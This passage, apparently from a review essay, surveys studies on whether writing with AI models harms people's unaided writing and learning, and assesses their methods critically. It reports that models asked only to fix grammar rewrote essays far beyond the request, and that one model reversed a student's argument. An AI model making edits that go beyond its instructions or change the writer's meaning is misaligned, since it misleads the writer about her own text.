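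Many ChatGPT users ask only for edits, and Abdulhai and colleagues tested how a model's edits differ from a writer's own. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which the students had revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students had and moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' modest changes moved them in various directions. The models did this to some extent even when told only to fix the grammar.

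One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. In a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed this to say that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, which supports the opposite conclusion. A student who read the edit carefully could have rejected it, but no writer was involved at that stage, so this comparison shows what models do to a draft when nobody checks their work.

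In 2024, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had already reported that essays people wrote with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, were more alike than essays people wrote alone. Essays written with the original GPT-3 showed no such increase in similarity. The increase came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Contractor and Reyes found no added similarity in a later trial. These results could all be correct if similarity depends on which model people use and how much of its text they keep.

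If so, the sameness is mostly in the texts. It matters to a teacher reading thirty similar essays, or to a newspaper editor who wants varied opinions. It doesn't show that the writers have become more alike, or that any of them would write a duller essay alone.

### Measuring a model's influence by similarity

Researchers can also compare a person's text with what the model suggested to that person. The difficulty is that two people who answer the same question will share some words and ideas anyway. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, dealt with this by also scoring people who had never seen the suggestion:

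estimated influence = average similarity among people who saw the suggestion − average similarity among people who did not

Suppose similarity is scored from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.45 for people who saw a suggestion and 0.30 for people who saw none. The estimated influence is the difference, 0.15. Without the second group, a researcher might attribute the whole 0.45 to the model.

Welzel and Vincent had 47 people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and complete one analytical and one creative task about it. They measured similarity in wording, structure and sentiment separately, because a writer might borrow the model's order of points but not its words. People who saw a complete answer from the AI wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. The experiment can't show whether a complete answer has more influence than an outline, because complete answers came only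 with the analytical task and outlines only with the creative one.

The baseline also has to come from people who wrote without AI. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their 54 recruits for using outside AI tools despite instructions not to. Any others they missed would have made the "unaided" writing look more like AI text, hiding some of the model's influence.

Even with a good baseline, similarity can be a poor guide to how much a model influenced a particular writer:

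| What the writer does | Similarity to the model's text | Model's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a paragraph | High | High |
| Has the model correct the commas in her own draft | High | Low |
| Takes the model's argument but rewrites every sentence | Low in wording, higher in meaning | High |
| Makes a point she had already planned | Fairly high | Low |
| Drops her own topic to argue against a suggestion | Varies | High |

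Comparing texts over time would help with some of these cases. A researcher who has the draft the writer gave the model can see that only the commas changed. But in the last case, the researcher would need to know what the writer had meant to write about, and she may never have written that down. Similarity is also not necessarily bad. Welzel and Vincent point out that imitating a good AI answer may improve a text.

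### From displaced practice to lost skill

When most people in a group can't quote the essays they wrote with a model, the model most likely wrote many of the sentences. A lack of personal voice in the essays also suggests this. Both are reasonable evidence that using the model replaced some of the writers' practice at drafting, and perhaps at planning.

Neither recall of an essay nor a sense of ownership over it measures how well a person can write alone. An experienced writer who uses a model may have had little left to learn from writing the essay unaided. A student who writes every word of his essay and can quote it perfectly may be repeating last year's mistakes. Researchers can still use poor recall and a weak sense of ownership to decide whose unaided writing to test.

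## Do people write worse once the model is taken away?

Few trials have tested people's writing after taking the model away, and none has found a clear decline. In the largest, people who had practised with AI wrote better afterwards than people who had practised alone. But the participants used AI for an hour at most, and some trials measured something close to writing rather than writing itself.

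### Practising a cover letter with AI

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) set out to test the belief that AI harms effort and learning, which their survey shows to be common. In October 2025, they and the polling company Gallup surveyed 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, of whom 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes them less smart and 62% that it makes them learn less.

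The researchers recruited 2,238 adults online for their first experiment. Everyone spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter and then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: use few words, make the text easy to read, make it easy to navigate, format it enough but not too much, and make it easy to respond to. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. One group practised on a new letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote text to follow the principles. Another practised on the same letter without the tool, and the third didn't practise. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite another letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

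The people who had practised with AI wrote the best letters. They scored 0.47 SD higher than those who hadn't practised and 0.38 SD higher than those who had practised alone, which means the average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of the people who had practised alone. The next day, 87% of the participants took another unaided test, and the AI group still led those who had practised alone by 0.41 SD, so the benefit was not just a fresh memory of the tool's letter.

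The AI group had also worked less hard, by their own account and by most of the researchers' measures. Lira and colleagues write that the group made roughly a quarter as many keystrokes as people practising alone, but this figure depends on the averaging method. The plain averages in their supplement are 383 keystrokes for the AI group and 431 for people practising alone, a difference of 11%. The gap is much larger on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to people who typed almost nothing. Some of the AI group probably did very little, while others typed as much as people practising alone. In the AI group, 95% changed the tool's text before submitting it.

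Lira and colleagues also showed the study's design to 150 other people and asked which group would learn most. About 65% expected people to learn more by practising alone than with AI. One respondent predicted that practising alone would force people to recall more and solve more problems, whereas "AI essentially just gives them the answer."

People seem to have learned from the AI's example, and working with the AI apparently added little. In another experiment, with 2,003 people, one group only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, without editing it or typing anything. On the unaided test, they scored 0.37 SD higher than people who had practised alone and about the same as people who had used the tool, although they had practised for over two minutes less. Among those the researchers tested again a day later, the lead over practising alone was 0.32 SD.

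This may explain why Liu and colleagues found the opposite with fractions, which people solved less well on their own after a few minutes of AI help. People can see most of what makes a cover letter good by reading it, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show them how to solve it. Lira and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result would hold for mathematics or programming.

They also compared the tool with human experts in an experiment with 2,997 people. Everyone first practised on a letter alone. The next day they revised it with the AI tool, with Google, or with comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average. In the unaided test that followed, the AI group scored 0.20 SD higher than the editor group and 0.46 SD higher than the Google group. This result, too, differed from what people had expected, as another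 150 forecasters rated the editors' likely helpfulness at 6.7 out of 10 and the AI's at 5.6.

### What the cover-letter score rewards

The scores came from GPT-4o, which rated every letter on the same five principles that the lesson had taught and the tool had applied. This is a fair way to find out whether people learned the lesson, but it is a narrow measure of writing. The results for each principle, on a scale from 0 to 10, show where the improvement was:

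| Principle | Practised alone | Practised with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few words | 3.84 | 4.12 | 0.28 |
| Easy to read | 6.03 | 6.21 | 0.18 |
| Easy to navigate | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |
| Formatting | 2.76 | 3.86 | 1.10 |
| Easy to respond to | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.21 |

Formatting and navigation account for over 70% of the total gain. The rating instructions for these two principles mention headings, bold type, and putting the most important information where readers will see it. In one sample, the tool turns a long paragraph about the applicant's strengths into a short list with a label on each item. People who had seen a letter like this learned to lay out their own letters similarly, which is useful, but their sentences became only slightly easier to read.

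To check GPT-4o's scores, Lira and colleagues had two people rate 100 of the letters. The two agreed with GPT-4o almost as closely as with each other, but they too were rating the five principles. When Anthropic's Claude did the rating, the AI group's lead over people who had practised alone was 0.28 SD rather than 0.38.

In the most independent check, readers compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of their comparisons, a small but real difference from the 50% won by those who had practised alone. In the experiment with editors, the AI group and the editors' group both won 51%, so readers' choices did not show the advantage over professional editors that the AI had in GPT-4o's scores.

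Practising alone was also a weak baseline. People practised for only about four minutes, and their writing afterwards was not significantly better than that of people who hadn't practised, even though they also received one AI-written suggestion for improving their letter. The experiment shows that people learn more from one good example than from four minutes of practice, but a student who gives up a term of essays loses far more practice than that.

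Participants rewrote somebody else's cover letter, which gave them practice in revising but very little in planning. A real applicant has to decide which jobs to mention and how to explain a year out of work. The participants had also just read a lesson that told them what to look for. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a cover letter at home, without that lesson, may send it without noticing why it works.

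People who practised writing with AI rated their own writing, and how much they had learned, about the same as people who practised alone. They had learned more, so if anything they underrated themselves rather than mistaking the model's skill for their own. But they had used AI for only one letter, and people who have sent AI-polished letters for a year might judge themselves differently.

### Essays a week after using AI

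Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested students on a task closer to ordinary coursework. In spring 2025, they brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College into supervised computer rooms. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool they liked and found ChatGPT already open on their computers. The others could use Google and Wikipedia but no AI.

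About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Graders, who didn't know which students had been allowed AI, rated this group's essays 0.34 SD higher, but ChatGPT had written some of the text. The more important results came about a week later, when 205 of the students returned and were given tests they hadn't known about. They answered ten questions about their topic and wrote a 20-minute essay on it, without AI or notes.

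The students who had been allowed AI the week before scored 0.21 SD higher on the questions and 0.24 SD higher on the essay. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, run from about −0.01 to 0.44 SD for the questions and −0.03 to 0.51 SD for the essay. Access to AI may have made no difference a week later, or it may have helped quite a lot. More than slight harm to the average student is unlikely, at least from one session.

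The gain was clearer right after the first session, when the AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on a short test. But some students, more of them from the AI group, broke the rules by looking up answers during that test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who later admitted to this, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. They found no such violations in the second session.

The experiment also measured how much writing practice AI displaced, which is the effect that worries people. Students without AI spent 53% of their time on writing activities such as drafting, editing and taking notes. Those allowed AI spent about five percentage points less, or less than two minutes of a 35-minute session, and used most of the difference for reading and searching.

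It is unclear how much of the later essay result reflects writing skill. Both essays were on the same topic, so students who remembered more about carbon capture had more to say. The difference in essay quality is about the same size as the difference in knowledge and could be entirely due to it. The graders' separate marks partly fit this explanation. The AI group's largest advantage was in using evidence and examples (0.35 SD), and its smallest was in organization (0.15 SD). Its advantage in style and clarity (0.27 SD) is harder to attribute to knowledge, although people tend to write more clearly about things they understand. Contractor and Reyes could have separated writing skill from knowledge by giving everyone new reading on a new topic for the second essay.

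The students' expectations were very different from those of Lira and colleagues' forecasters. Students who hadn't been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points. The actual difference was about 4 points.

### Tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with an economic model of a student who divides her effort between research, meaning reading and searching, and writing. She wants to get as much as possible out of the session:

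benefit = (value of knowledge × knowledge gained) + (value of a good essay × essay quality) − cost of effort

Research and writing both add to a writer's knowledge. The quality of her essay depends on what she knows and how much work she puts into writing it.

A student can use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it what a difficult paragraph means. This makes each minute of research more productive, so she has reason to do more of it, and she learns more. But she can also have ChatGPT write the essay. Her own reading and drafting then won't improve it, so she has less reason to do either. Delegating the essay also reduces the benefit of tutoring, because what she learns from ChatGPT's explanations no longer improves her essay.

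Whether a student delegates her essay to ChatGPT depends on how its essay compares with the one she would have written, and on how much she cares about learning. A student who wants only a good mark will delegate as soon as the model's essay is good enough, while one who is curious about CRISPR will keep writing her own until the model improves further. By this reasoning, more students should delegate to today's models than did to GPT-4o in the experiment, so the small average gain that Contractor and Reyes found might not hold with a better chatbot.

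Contractor and Reyes compared the model's predictions with records of what the students had asked ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 46 only had it explain things or comment on their work, 7 only had it do the work for them, and 20 did both. They call these groups augmentation, automation and mixed users.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay, with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
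| Explaining only | 46 | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Delegating only | 7 | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD |

The figures compare each group with the students who weren't allowed AI. They fit the model well, since the students who delegated handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage a week later. But this doesn't show that delegating made anyone learn less. The researchers randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but the students chose how to use it. Those who had it write the whole essay may have been less interested in the topic or more tired that day, and might have remembered little anyway. Five of the seven students who delegated were men, compared with about a quarter of those who used ChatGPT only for explanations, so the groups differed in at least one way from the start.

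Seven students are also too few to support a firm conclusion. The confidence interval for their later essays runs from about one SD worse than the comparison group to 0.7 SD better. An AI detector flagged 86% of the text in their first essays as machine-written, so the fall from +1.50 to −0.14 reflects the change from ChatGPT's writing to their own and doesn't show that their writing declined.

### Better essays and "metacognitive laziness"

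The phrase "metacognitive laziness" comes from an experiment that often appears in arguments about students' writing, although it didn't test how the students later wrote without help. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which took place in 2023 with 117 university students. (This is Yizhou Fan, not the Fan who described the stock–formation gap.) The students spent two hours reading and writing an essay in English, their second language, about the future of education. They then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise with ChatGPT, with an expert in academic writing who answered questions by chat, with software that checked their text, or with no extra help.

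The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than those of any other group, including the one with the human expert. The researchers had set up ChatGPT to give advice, not write the essay, but they noticed some students pasting in its example sentences. The students also took a ten-question test on AI in education, which the reading had covered, and another on AI in healthcare, to see whether they could apply what they had learned to a new field. The four groups scored about the same on both tests.

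"About the same" is an imprecise result here because each group had only 25 to 35 students. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, groups that small can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.7 SD or more. ChatGPT could have raised or lowered the students' knowledge by half that amount without the researchers noticing. The researchers also didn't ask the students to write a second essay alone, so the experiment can't show whether their writing got better or worse.

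The evidence for laziness comes from records of the students' clicks, scrolling and typing. Software sorted these actions into categories. Opening the marking criteria, for example, counted as "orientation", or working out what the task required. During the revision, the ChatGPT group planned and monitored their work about as often as the students with no help, and looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often.

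The difference was in the order in which students did things. Those in the ChatGPT group kept returning to ChatGPT after revising or evaluating their text, while those with no help tended to move between their text, the reading and the instructions. Students with the human expert also went back to the reading more. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT users left some of the judging to it. That is plausible, but a student who asks ChatGPT whether her second paragraph makes sense is also checking her work. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the study had no proper measure of metacognitive laziness.

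Later papers describe the results more confidently. In the paper on the stock–formation gap, Aysa Fan writes that the ChatGPT group monitored themselves less, although the counts show no such difference. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), a review, cites the experiment to support the claim that handing planning and checking to AI can stunt students' intrinsic motivation. But the experiment measured intrinsic motivation and found no difference among the four groups.

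Another trial suggests being careful about judging people's skill from the way they work. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, had 79 medical and nursing students and recent graduates write about 150 words interpreting charts of nurses' behaviour in a simulated hospital ward. Half used an assistant that only answered questions. The other half used one that led them through the charts, asking about each in turn and correcting their misreadings. Immediately afterwards, everyone wrote a similar text without an assistant, using new charts.

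The two groups' conversations differed greatly. People whose assistant took the lead more often connected what they saw in the charts to general ideas about teamwork, while people with the other assistant mostly asked for facts. Yet the type of assistant made no detectable difference to the texts they wrote alone. People who knew more about generative AI did slightly better alone, with 11% higher odds of a higher overall score for each additional standard deviation of knowledge.

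The trial by Jin and colleagues can't show whether AI helped or harmed anyone's writing, because all the participants used it for their first text and none wrote one without it beforehand. Jin and colleagues also point out that a test given immediately afterwards doesn't measure lasting learning.

### Trials with lawyers

Two recent trials tested lawyers or law students after taking AI away. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomized trial in which law students summarized legal materials, applied the rules to a case and revised their analysis. Those who had used AI early in the process did better later, when they worked without it, which surprised the researchers. The tasks build on each other, as Contractor and Reyes's essays do, so the students may have done better because they understood the law better.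 The discussion also covers risks of using AI for revision.

In the other trial, Contractor and Reyes report, David Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. After using it, senior lawyers did better on their own, but junior lawyers did not. Junior lawyers have more to learn from good examples, but they may lack the experience to recognize what makes a patent claim good, whereas anyone can see that a cover letter has headings.

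Some of the senior lawyers' improvement could have come from training rather than from the assistant itself. Autor's registered plan for what appears to be the same trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, combines access to the tool with training in using AI to draft patents.

### Minutes of use, days of delay

People who worry about losing the ability to write usually have years of use in mind. The trials with published details are much shorter:

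| Trial | Time with the model | Comparison group without AI | Unaided writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | About 4 minutes | Yes | Immediately and a day later |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Yes | A week later |
| Fan and colleagues | Up to an hour | Yes | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Part of a one-hour session | No | Immediately |

These trials are too short to detect skill loss through disuse, but they can test whether people learn less from writing something when AI helps. Lira and colleagues show that people don't always learn less, and Contractor and Reyes found no sign that the average student did. This is good evidence that AI help doesn't have to come at the expense of learning, but it is little help in predicting what happens to someone who lets a model write all her letters.

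With repeated use, the loss from not practising could outgrow the gain from reading AI examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AI letter a woman reads improves her unaided writing by 0.4 SD, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Her total gain can never exceed 0.8 SD. If lack of practice lowers her writing by 0.05 SD a month, that gain will be gone within 16 months, and she will then write worse than when she started. A one-day trial would still have found that AI helped her. Lira and colleagues also ask when repeated use might bring smaller gains or cause losses, and say that answering this will take studies in everyday settings.

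Testing people immediately after the model is taken away can also overstate the lasting harm. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study with Korean undergraduates who were used to AI, participants said they felt anxious and uncertain when the researchers reduced the AI assistance. Someone in that state may write badly for an hour and recover by the following week.

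No published trial appears to have had people write with a model for months and then compared their unaided writing with that of people who had not used one.

None of the longer studies that Aysa Fan reviewed shows whether people write worse once the model is taken away. Alsaiari and colleagues followed 329 students for a semester, but they compared different kinds of AI feedback and measured how often students revised their work. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower, but the test measured knowledge, not writing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of data from after ChatGPT's release, but all of it is on mathematics.

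## What do mathematics, programming and medicine show about skill loss?

Researchers can measure unaided performance more precisely in mathematics, programming and medicine than in essay writing, because a mathematics problem has a right answer, a program runs or fails, and a laboratory can confirm that a doctor has removed a precancerous growth. Essays have no test as definite as these. Some researchers in these fields have also followed people for months or years, whereas the writing trials gave people a model for an hour at most. But the tasks differ from writing, and the tools studied in medicine and accounting were not language models.

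### People learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the largest classroom experiment, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils came from about fifty classes and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an open chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4, but instructed to give hints instead of answers. A third group practised without AI.

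Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the guided tutor. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. This is a relative difference, equivalent to averaging about 50 marks instead of 60. Pupils who had used the tutor matched the group without AI, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported.

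A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were helping a great deal. Some pupils seem to have thought so too, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. The pupils with the open chatbot were studying new topics, so they had partly failed to form a skill, not necessarily lost one. Fan also cautions that the tutor's result suggests but does not prove that better design removes the harm.

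Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar gap among working programmers. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who programmed in Python every week but did not know Trio, a package of ready-made Python code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio. One group, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. On a quiz taken without AI a few minutes later, this group averaged 50% and the group that had coded by hand averaged 67%, an effect size of about −0.74. The gap, often quoted as "17%", is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coding group's score.

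According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. They fell furthest behind on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The engineers who worked by hand made more mistakes during the task, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that these engineers learned to debug by fixing their mistakes.

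Some engineers learned a lot with the assistant. Twelve mostly asked for explanations, alone or along with code, and scored about 69% on the quiz, based on the group averages Anthropic gives. Another twelve left the coding or debugging to the assistant and scored about 33%. Four of these asked it many questions, but only to get their code fixed, and had the lowest average of any group. However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the researchers sorted the patterns into "high-scoring" and "low-scoring" after seeing the quiz results, which guaranteed a gap.

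Participants also chose whether to ask for AI help in a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Those who had asked later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Slower solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the researchers use a statistical model to separate people's initial ability from what they gained.

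The quiz came minutes after the task, so it also can't show whether the gap lasts. Even so, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which infers AI-assisted practice from programmers' practice records, relies on Shen and Tamkin's 52-person experiment for its evidence of cause and effect.

In Barcaui's 2025 experiment with 120 students, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. Nobody could revise for the test, so it measured what students remembered, not how well they could have prepared for an ordinary exam. The scores also combine how much students learned with how much they forgot, and the chatbot could have affected either.

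Some experiments find no loss of skill. In one by Karny and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI helped them while they had it, but afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit.

### Experts who already had the skill

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had far more skill to lose than someone new to a topic. The 19 endoscopists worked at four clinics in Poland, had 28 years of experience on average, and had each examined more than 2,000 patients' bowels with a camera. One of the main aims of these examinations is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

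In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the system arrived with examinations from AI-free days in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

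A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because anything else that changed in those months could also have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

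The patients may have differed too. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations even with the AI on, less than they had found without it in the first period. In randomized trials, tools of this kind raise detection by about 8 points on average. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but the figures would look much the same if the doctors had lost some skill and the AI had only partly made up for it.

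Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. People who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next even if their skill stays the same, an effect called regression to the mean. The detection rate of the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to rule out chance. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean for the clinics that started with the highest rates. To separate the AI's effect from other causes, they would have needed similar clinics that did not introduce it during the same months.

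Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who gets used to an alarm might look less carefully when it is off.

A Norwegian trial helps to distinguish these possibilities because it took the AI away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

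| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline in the Polish clinics may have been temporary and would disappear once doctors stopped working with the tool. But the experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI and may have largely ignored it, in which case they would not have become dependent on it. Their result also doesn't rule out a real effect, because the confidence interval runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise.

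Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation, which seems right.

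All these studies used an image detector, not a language model. The detector marks a spot on a screen, which the doctor can then examine and judge. A language model that writes a letter does nearly all of the task, and its text may also persuade the reader that it is right. Sánchez proposes that people can check a flagged spot with little effort, but that checking a conclusion in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. If so, people have more reason to skip the work with a language model than with an image detector. Nobody has tested whether they also lose more skill.

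### After years of automation

Researchers have studied the effects of automation for much longer in aviation and accounting. Trattner cites research on pilots in automated cockpits, whose flying skills declined when they rarely practised them. The decline was most evident in cognitive skills such as navigating and recalling procedures. This matters for writing, which is almost entirely cognitive.

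Accountants are a closer parallel to office workers who write. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had relied for more than a decade on software that automated part of the work. When the firm withdrew the software, its staff struggled to do that work themselves. The researchers describe a circle in which people who rely on software become complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does, check its results less and stop maintaining their own knowledge. They then have to rely on it even more. The staff and their managers may not have noticed the loss while the software was running.

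This is one of the few cases where exposure lasted as long as people fear it will with language models. But it covers a single firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the researchers reconstructed the decline from what people told them. Staff also change over a decade, so some of the accountants had probably forgotten how to do the work, while others may have joined later and never learned it.

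### Homework before and after ChatGPT

If many students now let AI do their homework, the effects should appear in the records of large learning platforms. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for them in ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The platform doesn't record whether students use ChatGPT, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds. A graph problem, in which she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, is much harder to hand over. The researchers then estimated:

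shift = change on word problems since ChatGPT − change on graph problems since ChatGPT

Comparing word problems with graph problems cancels out any change that affects both equally, such as a weaker year group or a faster website. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who presumably have less freedom to use chatbots.

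For the effect on learning, the researchers turned to a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others take it at home:

| Word problems relative to graph problems, over 11 quarters | Supervised test | Unsupervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No change | 12% less |
| Odds of a correct answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |

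Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so when the odds fall by 25%, the share of right answers falls by less than 25%. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, their odds were 1.5. A 25% drop lowers the odds to about 1.13, or 53% right. The confidence interval is wide, so in this example the new share could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%.

The unsupervised results are strong evidence that students use AI on tests they take at home, but the supervised results are much weaker evidence that they learn less. Although the records of study time cover 3.2 million interactions, the supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers. The researchers assumed that the effect grew steadily from quarter to quarter. When they assumed instead that it came all at once, the drop in the odds was 18% and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

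The researchers argue that only AI would both lower supervised scores and raise scores at home. But the two results could have separate causes. If students had become worse at reading long questions for some other reason, their supervised scores on word problems would fall, while students at home could still get answers from ChatGPT. The test data begin in the summer of 2020, so most of the "before" period fell during the pandemic, which may have affected the two kinds of problem differently. The homework and test data also come from different students, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

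AI could also have lowered scores without making anyone's practice less effective. Students usually take the placement test at home, practise on the platform, then retake the test. If a student uses ChatGPT the first time, the platform may record that she knows topics she doesn't and give her less practice in them.

A study from China supports the same conclusion. Trattner, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils for 30 months and estimated that after pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. They also found longer-term losses in entrance exam scores. The estimate assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. That assumption would fail if pupils turned to AI because they were starting to struggle.

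These two studies and the Turkish experiment make it fairly likely that some pupils learn less mathematics because AI does their homework. The experiment shows cause and effect over a few sessions, and the records suggest that something similar may be happening over years.

### How much carries over to writing?

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pools earlier studies and finds no significant difference between disciplines in how generative AI affects students' results. This doesn't show that the subject is unimportant, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. There are also reasons specific to writing both for and against applying findings from other subjects to it.

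The results from mathematics probably apply best to planning an essay. A student who has a model devise her essay's argument is in much the same position as a pupil who copies a solution, because the finished argument doesn't show which points the writer considered and dropped. Wording and layout are easier to pick up from a finished text, as people did in Lira and colleagues' experiments. A model could therefore improve a student's sentences while she learns less about working out what to say. Contractor and Reyes's trial fits this idea, since the AI group's smallest advantage a week later was in organization. However, the differences between the separate marks could easily be due to chance.

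Programming is more like writing than mathematics is, because a programmer also composes a text that could take many forms. The engineers who had used AI were weakest at finding faults. If the same is true of prose, someone who delegates her first drafts to AI may also learn less about revising, even if she reads every draft before sending it.

Losing practice could be less harmful in writing than in mathematics, because writing has no single right answer. A pupil who solves a problem alone can look up whether her answer is correct, but someone who writes a confusing paragraph may never find out. Practice without feedback probably teaches less, so a learner who replaces it with a model's comments might learn more. The same lack of feedback means that a writer gets little warning when her skill is fading. Pupils eventually sit an exam, whereas the accountants discovered their loss only when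 the software was gone.

The Turkish pupils had six hours of sessions on topics they were just learning, so their exam results are weak evidence about someone who has written for thirty years. A pupil who takes shortcuts in a few essays can make up the practice later, because almost every school subject requires writing, but not if she takes shortcuts in every subject until she leaves school.

For adults, the closest parallels are the pilots and accountants, whose skills faded in tasks they had largely stopped doing. Few people stop writing altogether, but an engineer who has a model write all her long reports for ten years has stopped doing that task. Texting friends and leaving notes for colleagues probably won't keep her in practice at organizing forty pages of evidence.

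## Does using a model reduce contact with other people?

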